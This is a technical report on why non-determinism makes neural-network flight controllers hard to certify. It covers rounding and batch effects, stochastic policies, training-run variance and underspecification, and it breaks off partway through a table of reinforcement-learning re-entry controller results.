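# Why non-determinism makes neural networks hard to certify for safety-critical control, and how engineers respond

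## What is a learned controller, and in what sense is it non-deterministic?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples or by trial and error. Engineers have built such networks to find runways and other aircraft in camera images, to give collision-avoidance advice, and to move the control surfaces of an aircraft in flight. Before a safety-critical product enters service, its makers must convince an authority that it will behave acceptably. In civil aviation this is a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA); for military aircraft and weapons it is usually a body within the armed forces. The rules for certification were developed for software that people write line by line, and neural networks fit them badly. Engineers,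 officials and journalists often attribute this to "non-determinism", a word that covers several unrelated difficulties. Some of these need not arise in a network whose weights stay fixed.

### A small example

A learned controller is a control function whose behaviour comes from training a neural network, where a conventional controller's behaviour comes from equations or rules that engineers wrote. Consider a toy version that holds an aircraft at a chosen height. It has two inputs: *e*, the number of metres by which the aircraft is below its target, and *c*, its rate of climb in metres per second. The network forms two weighted sums and passes each through a function known as ReLU, max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

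h₁ = max(0, 0.5e − 2c − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5e + 2c − 1)

A final weighted sum, u = 0.3h₁ − 0.3h₂, gives the elevator command in degrees, where positive values mean nose-up. If the aircraft is 20 metres low and climbing at 1 metre per second, h₁ is 7, h₂ is 0, and the command is 2.1 degrees nose-up. The elevator moves, the aircraft responds, and a fiftieth of a second later the sensors read 19.98 metres and 1.02 metres per second. The same arithmetic then gives 2.085 degrees. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's output changes the state of the vehicle, and the changed state becomes the next input. A small error in one command carries over into every later one, so a controller has to be right over whole sequences of steps.

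A real network does the same kind of arithmetic on a larger scale. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) puts the number of intermediate computations at "often millions". Nobody could set the weights for that many computations by hand, so a training algorithm sets them.

In supervised learning, the algorithm trains a network on examples that include the right answer. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes a traffic detector trained on images in which people have labelled the aeroplanes, birds and drones. The algorithm measures the gap between the network's output and the label, adjusts each weight slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times. Researchers have also used supervised learning to compress the logic of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, into neural networks. That logic is a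 large decision table, and its entries served as the right answers.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it examples of correct outputs. The network controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and a formula written by engineers scores the result of each step. This score, called the reward, might go up for staying near the target height and down for a violent manoeuvre. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Engineers define good flying through the formula, and the network learns during training which manoeuvres score well.

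Once training has ended and the makers install the network with weights that no longer change, it is a frozen network.

### What certification asks of conventional software

Certification starts from the consequences of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aeroplanes, defines a failure condition as one that affects the aircraft or people and to which one or more failures or errors have contributed. The FAA sorts these conditions into five classes by severity and links each class to a probability. Severity also determines the design assurance level (DAL), the rigour that the authority requires of the software or hardware involved.

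| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
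| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less (for reference only) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The top row is the source of the well-known target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, so it allowed one accident per ten million hours from those causes. Checking that total by adding up every hazard proved laborious, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA denies that it is a goal for accident rates. The FAA also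 requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Probabilities of this kind suit parts that break at a measurable rate. A software mistake is present from the day someone makes it, and wear doesn't change it. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. For a complex system, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical (the arithmetic is in a later section) and allows development assurance instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

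The usual guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes it as a set of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they are satisfied. More objectives apply at level A than at level D. The central part of the guidance is a chain from requirements to code to tests. In Wong's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, a specialist in the field, explains that high-level requirements express what the software should do at its boundary with the rest of the system. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly.

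For a conventional height-holding program, a high-level requirement might be that the program leaves the elevator alone if the aircraft will be within two metres of the target in four seconds at its present rate of climb, and otherwise corrects in proportion to the excess. The low-level requirement turns this into a formula, with d = e − 4c. If d is greater than 2, the program commands 0.15(d − 2) degrees nose-up; if d is less than −2, it commands 0.15(d + 2) degrees, which is nose-down; otherwise it commands zero. A programmer writes a few lines of code to implement this, and a tester tries values of d just below, at and just above 2. Every requirement must be traceable to code and tests, and every line of code to a requirement, because a line without one may do something nobody intended. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests run.

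Four words recur in this work, and people outside it often swap them. Validation asks whether the requirements are complete and correct: is two metres the right tolerance? Verification asks whether the product meets the requirements, whatever their merit. Assurance is the whole planned body of work that gives confidence and evidence on these points, and certification is the authority's formal decision that the design complies with the regulations. (Machine-learning practitioners also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean data held back from training to compare candidate networks. That is a different activity.)

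### A frozen network is a fixed function

The Air Current defines a deterministic program as one that always generates the same output from a given input. The toy network is deterministic by that definition, because inputs of 20 and 1 always give 2.1 degrees in every copy of the controller. Adding a million weights would make the sum longer, but the network would still be deterministic.

People who work on certification have repeatedly pointed out that a trained model is not inherently random. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a model is a function determined by its weights, provided that the code running it is deterministic and the model has stopped learning. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) calls a trained model "just a mathematical function", and the FAA's 2024 slides on the roadmap state that "Learned AI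 creates deterministic algorithms". In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the outputs of such systems probabilistic in the sense that they reflect statistical patterns in the training data, but add that they are "neither random nor unpredictable".

Two flights controlled by the same frozen network will still differ because the wind and sensor noise differ. This is also true of a conventional autopilot, which is not considered non-deterministic on that account.

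The common claim that learned controllers are non-deterministic is therefore false in the narrow sense, but serious sources make it. EUROCAE, which writes European avionics standards, has a working group drafting guidance for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page that sets out the group's aims, says AI systems differ from other avionics software in their "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, a US Air Force release, credits practice dogfights by the X-62A, a modified F-16, with proving that aerospace can use "non-deterministic artificial intelligence" safely. Kohler attributes the earlier prohibition of machine learning to high risk and the lack of independent control, neither of which has much to do with repeatability. The Air Current treats this as loose usage,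 since people sometimes call conventional software "deterministic" simply to distinguish it from machine learning, although a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic too.

The FAA describes AI as both deterministic and non-deterministic. Its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms". Its roadmap classes trained and static systems as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", but later calls for testing tools compatible with "the stochastic nature of AI". The agency is probably using "non-deterministic" in several senses rather than contradicting its own definition.

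### Four things people mean

Execution non-determinism is non-determinism in the literal sense, where the same weights and the same input give different outputs. One cause is rounding, which can make two machines disagree in the last digits when they add the same numbers in a different order. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that subtle discrepancies can also arise when developers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on modest avionics hardware. The other cause is deliberate randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points to sampling-based decoding, in which a language model draws its next word at random from a list of weighted candidates, so identical inputs can give different outputs. An aircraft's elevator controller has no need for this kind of random choice.

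Training variance means that engineers who train twice by the same procedure, on the same data or in the same simulator, get two networks that behave differently. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* describes the outcome of training as "highly stochastic" and counts this among the substantial problems for certification. Evidence about the network that engineers tested last year may not carry over to the one they retrain this year. Training variance does not make the installed product vary, because only one of the networks is used in flight.

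Input sensitivity is how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. In the toy network, a change of one metre in height shifts the command by at most 0.15 degrees, which can be checked from the weights. Large networks offer no such assurance. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* notes that the nonlinearity that makes them flexible also allows the output to change suddenly between nearly identical images. The network still gives the same output each time it receives the same image, although these sudden changes can look random to an observer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA now lists sensitivity among the characteristics for which applicants will have to set requirements and supply evidence.

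Online adaptation means changing a controller's weights or gains while it is in service. The same sensor reading can then produce different commands at different times, and earlier tests will have been done on a different version of the controller. The FAA's main distinction is between "learned" AI, which is static in operation, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. It argues that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the safety case would have to cover the learning process itself, which the agency leaves to research. A manufacturer may still record data in flight, retrain on the ground and issue an update, but the FAA treats the result as a new version that must go through safety assurance again.

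### The missing specification

Suppose a manufacturer removes all four difficulties and presents a frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input, and changes its output only slightly when the input changes slightly. The authority can still ask why the command at some point is 2.1 degrees and not 3. With conventional software, an engineer can answer by finding the relevant line in the requirements document, but no such line exists for the network.

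The toy network's eight weights and the conventional program above compute exactly the same function. A little algebra turns the two ReLU expressions into the rule about four seconds and two metres. They differ only in where the rule came from. Somebody wrote down the program's rule, argued over the tolerance and checked the code against it, whereas the network's rule emerged from training and a reader has to work it out afterwards. That takes a minute with eight weights. With thousands, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, assume that it is practically impossible to match the values of the weights to the functions they carry out. In a conventional project, according to the FAA, designers derive each layer of requirements from the one above, but with a learned implementation "those links are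 broken". Anyone can run the network to find out what it does for a given input, but nobody can predict the result from the design documents.

This complaint probably explains much of the imprecise talk about determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". That is a fair description, but it concerns how requirements lead to code rather than how the network runs. The paper also claims that neural networks do not always give the same output for the same input, and offers as a reason that their behaviour does not follow directly from a requirements specification. The reason is true but does not support the claim, because a function can be perfectly repeatable without having a specification.

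How much is missing depends on the task. One use the FAA proposes to study is a network that approximates equations too slow to solve in flight. That network, like those compressed from the ACAS Xu table, has a reference answer for every input, so engineers can measure its errors. The FAA's list also includes networks that interpret images. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels depict an aircraft, which is why engineers train a network for the task. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has a written reward, but the reward scores results and does not state the right command for each set of readings.

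Where no reference exists, the data or the simulator partly serves as the requirements, so a gap in the data becomes a gap in the specification. Developers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and try to cover it with data. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities that give confidence in the data, the training and the network's performance on new inputs. Later parts of this report describe the processes that authorities have built on it.

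Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way around the broken chain for software of low criticality. The network is trained before the software process begins, and it then serves as the low-level requirement from which programmers write the code. Nobody can trace that requirement to a higher-level one or check that it makes sense, but this is acceptable at level D because the DO-178C objectives for low-level requirements apply only at levels A, B and C. The missing specification remains an obstacle at those higher levels, where a mistake would do more harm and where a network that steers an aircraft will often belong.

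Even when engineers cannot specify the right elevator angle for every reading, they can still require that the angle never exceed ten degrees, or that a collision-avoidance system never advise a turn towards a nearby intruder. They can check a network against such limits with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. They can also use runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks the learned controller's commands during operation and replaces or corrects any that would break a limit.

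## Can one trained network give different outputs for the same input?

It can, and the usual cause is rounding. With exact arithmetic, a frozen network would return one answer for each input on every machine.

### The order of addition

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a fixed count of significant digits and a scale, as scientific notation does. Single precision, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits. In that format (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000 before subtracting. The regrouped sum (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports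 that adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

A network consists largely of such sums, so adding the terms in a different order usually changes the last digits of its output. This hardly affects an elevator command. In the toy height-holding network, reordering the three terms of h₁ when the aircraft is 19.98 metres low shifts the command by less than a millionth of a degree.

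The effect can be much larger when a program uses the outputs to choose between options. Suppose a collision-avoidance network scores each advisory and the program picks the one with the highest score, on a computer that keeps three significant digits. The score for "turn left" is the sum of 4.56 and four contributions of 0.004, and the score for "turn right" is 4.57. If the computer starts from 4.56, each small addition gives 4.564, which rounds back to 4.56, and the advisory is "turn right". If it adds the small numbers first, they come to 0.016, the total of 4.576 rounds to 4.58, and the advisory is "turn left". In single precision, the two scores would have to agree to about seven digits for this to happen. Many large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three digits, and near-ties are common in that format.

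### What changes the order

Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many cores and then combine the parts. In an atomic addition, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on small timing differences and can vary between runs of the same program. Some libraries also time several algorithms and use the fastest, which may differ from run to run.

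The order of addition can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of inputs the computer processes together. With a large batch, a library can give each core a whole sum. With a single input, that would leave most cores idle, so the library may split each sum among several cores, which changes the order.

Researchers disagree about what makes a language model's outputs vary. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete, because a language model producing text typically performs no atomic additions, the operations in which thread order would affect the result. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns the same bits every time. The company instead attributes the variation to batch size, which depends on how many requests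 reach the server at about the same time. The server is deterministic given everyone's requests, but users can't see each other's requests, so their answers seem to vary for no reason.

The evidence favours this second account. The variation disappeared when the company rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The main experiment by Yuan and colleagues varied batch size and hardware, so it cannot show that thread timing was responsible.

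### Measurements on large models

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen language model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set to always take the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of choosing randomly, yet it gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the lab repeated the test with rewritten computing routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

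Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller language models under twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also always took the most probable token. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations in bfloat16 and did not vary in single precision. On a larger set of problems, over 90% of that model's answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in single precision. At one such point, the two leading candidates had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, so a tiny error was enough to reverse their order.

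Image generators can also produce different images from the same prompt and random seed. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on three types of GPU, comparing each image generated alone with the same image generated in a batch. Exact repeats of a run always gave identical pixels, but batching changed nearly every image in most models, including all 2,504 batched images in one bfloat16 test. The new image was usually a reasonable alternative, but in one case batching corrupted the digits on a scoreboard that the model had drawn correctly when it generated the image alone.

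In a separate test on one model, Conde and colleagues swapped the other prompts in the batch and moved the target prompt to different positions. The target image did not change, which suggests that the batch's size mattered, not its contents. Moving the model to another type of GPU changed all 100 of its images by about as much as batching did. One of the six generators, HiDream-O1, gave identical images at every batch size in bfloat16 and changed only in an 8-bit floating-point format, so even a large model's output on a GPU need not vary.

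### What carries over to a small controller

None of these experiments involved a flight controller. The largest source of variation they found was a change in batch size, but an installed controller serves a single aircraft and processes one set of sensor readings at a time, so its batch size never changes. Its hardware and software also stay the same from flight to flight. The exact repeats in the image study suggest that such a controller would always give the same output for the same input, even on a GPU, provided its makers avoid atomic additions and fix the choice of algorithm.

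The discrepancies between the training computer and the avionics hardware persist in deployment, and ordinary deployment software can make them worse. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), this software is usually an interpreter that accepts any network and decides at run time which accelerator runs each part.

Near-ties can also occur in a controller that chooses between discrete actions, and small differences can grow there too. A language model reads its own earlier words, so one changed word affects everything after it. Similarly, an aircraft that turns left in one run and right in another will meet different situations from then on. A controller with a continuous output is less sensitive to rounding, because a stable closed loop corrects microscopic errors in the elevator position along with the much larger errors caused by gusts. Rounding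 can still cause false alarms when two onboard computers run the same network and a comparator treats any disagreement as a fault. Engineers must then make the outputs match bit for bit or set the comparator to allow small differences.

### Controllers that choose at random

In reinforcement learning, engineers introduce a different kind of variation on purpose. A controller cannot discover a better manoeuvre in training if it always repeats its current best one. Many algorithms therefore train the network to output a probability distribution over actions, called a stochastic policy, and draw each action at random from it. For the height-holding task, the network might output a mean of 2.1 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.4. The simulator might then receive 1.8 degrees one time and 2.6 another for identical readings.

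Engineers usually fix this by turning off sampling after training. The installed controller commands the mean, 2.1 degrees, or, if it chooses among separate advisories, the most probable one. The product no longer includes the random generator, so the controller's output depends only on its inputs.

Engineers have to test the deterministic version of the controller separately, because the training scores were measured while it chose actions at random. Using the mean action can also be a bad choice. If the network gives equal probability to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the average command steers straight into it. Taking the most probable action avoids this, but when two actions are almost equally probable, a small change in the input can switch the controller from one to the other. Randomness is also useful in some tasks, such as evading an opponent who can learn to predict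 a fixed response.

A manufacturer that wants to keep the random choice can record the seed, the number from which a computer generates its pseudo-random sequence. Conde and colleagues reran an image generator that uses random sampling and got exactly the same images from the same seed and batch. Reusing the seed makes a test repeatable, but the command still depends on the random sequence as well as the sensor readings, so testers would still have to examine the whole range of actions that the controller might select.

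### Fixing the arithmetic

The direct cure for order effects is to write down the order and keep to it. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail at which a developer can describe a trained network to the people who will install it:

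| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | Also the number formats, and what happens when a value is too large for them |
| SL2 | Also the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | Also which hardware unit does each operation, and how it rounds |

The installed network and the trained one agree to the last bit only at SL3. Doing the arithmetic in the same order is not enough to guarantee this, because many processors can multiply and add in a single step that rounds once instead of twice, and the compiler, which translates the source code for the processor, may or may not use that step. A compiler may also keep an intermediate result in a register that holds extra digits, or move it to memory and round it.

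Bit-for-bit agreement is hard to achieve, so Valot and colleagues propose an error budget for cases that do not need it. Suppose the requirement allows a maximum error of 0.5 degrees against a reference command, and the trained network's largest error on the test data is 0.45 degrees. The installed network's error cannot exceed the trained network's error plus the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.05 degrees on those data, the installed network also meets the requirement. If the trained network's largest error were already 0.5 degrees, the installed network would have to match it exactly. The comparison covers only the inputs in the data set, and a discrepancy too small to affect such a test can still invalidate a mathematical proof about the network. A later section discusses this problem.

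*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) automated much of this work. ACETONE reads the description of a trained network and writes an equivalent program in C, a language long used in avionics. The program computes the layers one at a time in a fixed order and stores the results in memory that it reserves in advance. ACETONE handles feed-forward networks, in which information passes from input to output without looping back.

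De Albuquerque Silva reports the largest error for several generated programs in *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*. It was zero for a 16-layer network in double precision and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for a network in single precision. One network compressed from the ACAS Xu table also had no error, and another had an error of 0.0046. An error of 0.0046 matters if the scores of the two best advisories can be close enough for it to change their order.

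Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole count of some small unit, such as thousandths of a degree. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order doesn't matter. With 32-bit integers, both versions of the sum with 100,000,000 give 1. For the same reason, an integer network on De Albuquerque Silva's list had zero error. However, engineers must round the weights to the chosen unit, which produces a slightly different network that they have to test again. They must also show that no total overflows.

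Storing the weights as integers does not guarantee the same output for the same input. The 8-bit integer versions in the image study compressed only the weights, and the output of one model, Emu3.5, still changed with the batch. Rounding order can still matter in such a design because the sums are computed in floating point.

### Fixing the time

A controller that always produces the same output for the same input can still fail if the output comes too late. If the height-holding network must produce a command every 20 milliseconds, certification needs evidence that it always finishes within that time. Engineers calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take on a given processor for any input. Feed-forward networks suit this analysis because they do almost the same operations for every input, and the loops in the C code repeat a known number of times.

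Number formats also affect timing. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a controller for a small racing car that must respond every 100 milliseconds. According to the paper, the time that floating-point calculations take can be hard to predict, in which case nobody can guarantee that the controller will meet its deadline.

The bounds are manageable for small networks. The two ACAS Xu programs on De Albuquerque Silva's list need at most 29 million and 137 million processor cycles. At a billion cycles per second, they would take at most about 0.03 and 0.14 seconds, which is fast enough for advice once a second but too slow for the elevator loop.

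Image networks are far more demanding. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, analysed a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and obtained a bound of 29 billion cycles on one core, or 29 seconds at the same speed. Using four cores reduced the bound by only 8%, because two early layers accounted for over 80% of it and the method did not split them between cores. The analysis tool could not model the board they ran the code on, so they calculated the bounds for a different chip. They also added a margin for delays from cores competing for memory instead of analysing those delays.

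GPUs and other accelerators would supply the missing speed, but Aït-Aïssa and colleagues judge that the aeronautical sector "is not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators". The sector is still moving from single-core to multi-core processors, and because of certification costs, safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores at once. The board's memory also limits network size.

### How far the problem is solved

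For a small frozen controller on an ordinary processor, engineers can eliminate execution non-determinism with known methods. They can fix the order of operations, remove random choice, bound the running time and measure how far the deployed version differs from the trained network. Predictable code need not be slow on a small processor. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* reports measured worst-case times 62% lower on average than those of TensorFlow Lite, a common deployment package. The main limitation is size, because the network has to fit the memory and speed of a processor whose timing engineers can analyse.

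GPUs can produce repeatable output, but it takes longer. Thinking Machines Lab's fixed-order routines took 42 seconds on a job that the standard software finished in 26, and an earlier version took 55. According to Yuan and colleagues, running in single precision instead of bfloat16 doubles memory use and running time, and a few answers still differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical bits on different GPU designs by restricting all arithmetic to one standard multiply-and-add operation. That would help a manufacturer whose training and target computers both use GPUs. A large image network in an aircraft would also need a defensible bound on its running time, which identical bits do not provide.

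## Why do two training runs produce two different controllers?

Fixing the arithmetic makes a frozen network repeatable, but a second training run with the same recipe usually produces different weights. This training variance becomes a certification problem when a manufacturer wants to retrain the network.

### Where the randomness comes in

A training algorithm draws the starting weights at random, because hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical adjustments and never learn different things. It then takes the examples in small batches and reshuffles them on every pass through the data (an epoch). With images, it often flips or crops each picture at random to add variety (data augmentation). Some training methods also switch off random parts of the network at each step. Reinforcement learning adds randomness in the choice of actions, and often uses a simulator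 that randomly varies the wind or the vehicle's mass.

A programmer can make all these draws repeatable by fixing their seeds. Fixing seeds doesn't remove rounding differences in low-level GPU libraries, because they come from the order in which the processor adds numbers. These differences are very small. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found a difference of 0.003% when they tested a single operation.

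Reinforcement learning is especially likely to produce different controllers from run to run, because the controller's actions determine which situations it trains on. If the controller pitches the aircraft up early in one run and down in another, the two runs soon train on different flights.

### How a tiny difference grows

A controller with one hidden unit and two weights, *a* and *b*, is even smaller than the height-holding network. Its command is u = b × max(0, a × e), where *e* is again how many metres too low the aircraft is. It has two training examples. An aircraft one metre low should get one degree nose-up, and an aircraft one metre high should get one degree nose-down.

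Suppose both weights start at +0.0000000001. Only the first example then activates the unit, so only that example affects the weights. With a suitable step size, each training step increases both weights by about 10%, and after about 250 steps they are close to 1. The trained controller corrects properly when the aircraft is low but does nothing when it is high. If both weights start at −0.0000000001 instead, they end close to −1, and the controller corrects only when the aircraft is high. Both controllers have the same average error on the training examples.

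A real network can fit both examples, but it also has thousands of units that a small change can tip either way. Summers and Dinneen found no such effect in linear models, which have no hidden layer. When they changed one bit of one starting weight, the trained models still made identical predictions on every test image. Adding a single hidden layer made the results vary.

### Measuring each source

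Summers and Dinneen gave each source of randomness its own seed, except the GPU library, which they could only switch between repeatable and non-repeatable operation. To test a seeded source, they trained 100 networks, changing only that source's seed each time. To test the library, they left it non-repeatable and fixed everything else. The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes and were right about 90% of the time.

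| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two networks disagreed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Accuracy barely changed from run to run, but any two networks gave different answers for about one image in ten. Overall accuracy doesn't show this disagreement because the networks make their mistakes on different images.

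The last row shows the effect of changing a single weight by the smallest amount that single precision allows. In one such pair, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, though both ended at about 90%. Runs that stayed identical for the first 50 of their 500 epochs, before the randomness began, varied almost as much as the others, so the early epochs were not unusually sensitive.

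A year earlier, Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained one image classifier 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. With the seeds fixed, the standard deviation was still 74% as large for accuracy and 87% as large for loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce. They concluded that GPU arithmetic was the dominant source of the variation. In terms of variance, which adds across independent sources, the remaining shares would be about 55% and 76%.

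Assigning each source of randomness a share of the variation would be misleading. In Summers and Dinneen's table, the GPU library alone produces 85% of the standard deviation seen when all sources vary, and the starting weights alone produce 88%, so these figures cannot be shares of one total. Any one source is enough to cause most of the variation, so removing the others achieves little.

### Training that repeats exactly

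Both studies describe the software of their time. Morin and Willetts thought that repeatable training would probably require resetting the GPU to a known state, which customers of a shared cloud service could not do. Summers and Dinneen could already switch off the library's variation, though this reduced speed by about 15%. By 2022, Jahn and Siebert, in *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter*, cited the problem and avoided it with newer software for deterministic training on GPUs. They work for a German company that makes passenger counters for buses and trains.

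For training to be repeatable, reinforcement learning also needs a simulator that behaves the same way in every run. Many robotics simulators run as a separate program and exchange messages with the controller, so a command may take effect one physics step later in one run than in another. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, put both in a single program that advances them in turn. They then trained a simulated quadrotor to hover. In five training runs with the same seed, the weights matched exactly at every checkpoint and the final score was always 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. All runs used the same hardware, and the guarantee of repeatability covers readings such as position and speed but not simulated camera images.

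Engineers can now repeat a training run bit for bit, at least on one machine, but training is still sensitive to tiny changes. The one-bit experiment suggests that if they correct one mislabelled picture and retrain with the old seed, the new network will differ from the old one about as much as if they had changed the seed.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

This matters because networks that pass the same test are not all interchangeable, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different networks that score equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these networks over the others, so the one a run produces depends on chance.

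The height-holding task shows how this can happen. Suppose that in every recorded flight the rate of climb was one-twentieth of the height error, so an aircraft 20 metres low was always climbing at 1 metre per second. The first hidden unit of the original network computes 0.5e − 2c − 1, which equals 0.4e − 1 on these flights. A second network that uses 0.4e − 1 instead, and its mirror image in the second unit, does not depend on the rate of climb. No test drawn from the recorded flights could distinguish the two networks, because they give the same commands on all of them. For example, both command 2.1 degrees when the aircraft is 20 metres low and climbing at 1 metre per second. But if a gust makes the aircraft climb at 4 metres per second while it is still 20 metres low, the original network commands only 0.3 degrees, and the other still commands 2.1.

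D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its rank on the damaged images. The standard deviation depended on the type of damage and was only 0.3 points for altered brightness.

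The separately trained copies failed by different amounts. The training data alone can't explain this, because it would have made every copy fail in the same way. Engineers therefore learn little about one copy by testing another.

Starting each run from the same pre-trained weights did not solve the problem. Among 30 larger classifiers that differed only in the final stage of training, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 points on the standard test to 1.9 on images with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues also examined classifiers of retinal photographs. Two that differed only in their seed had almost equally reliable confidence levels on images from the four types of camera used in training, but not on images from a fifth. A manufacturer that replaces an aircraft's camera would have to consider whether the new one could expose similar differences.

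### Seeds in learned control

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings but different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. According to a statistical test, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 0.0016.

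Some more recent control studies publish results for each seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) compared an industry-standard controller, a purely learned one, and a combination that adds the network's commands to the conventional ones. They tested each in 100 simulated conditions, varying the vehicle's mass, its balance and the speed of its flaps. They counted a descent as a success if the vehicle followed the whole trajectory.

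| Controller | Seed | Success | Angle-of-attack error exceeded 5% of the time | Bank-angle error exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | – | 79% | 0.67° | 1.43° |
| Learned only | 0 | 100% | 0.63° | 1.63° |
| Learned only | 1 | 99% | 0.62° | 1.82° |
| Learned only | 2 | 98% | 0.55° | 0.98° |
| Combined | 0 | 93% | 0.34° | 0.59° |
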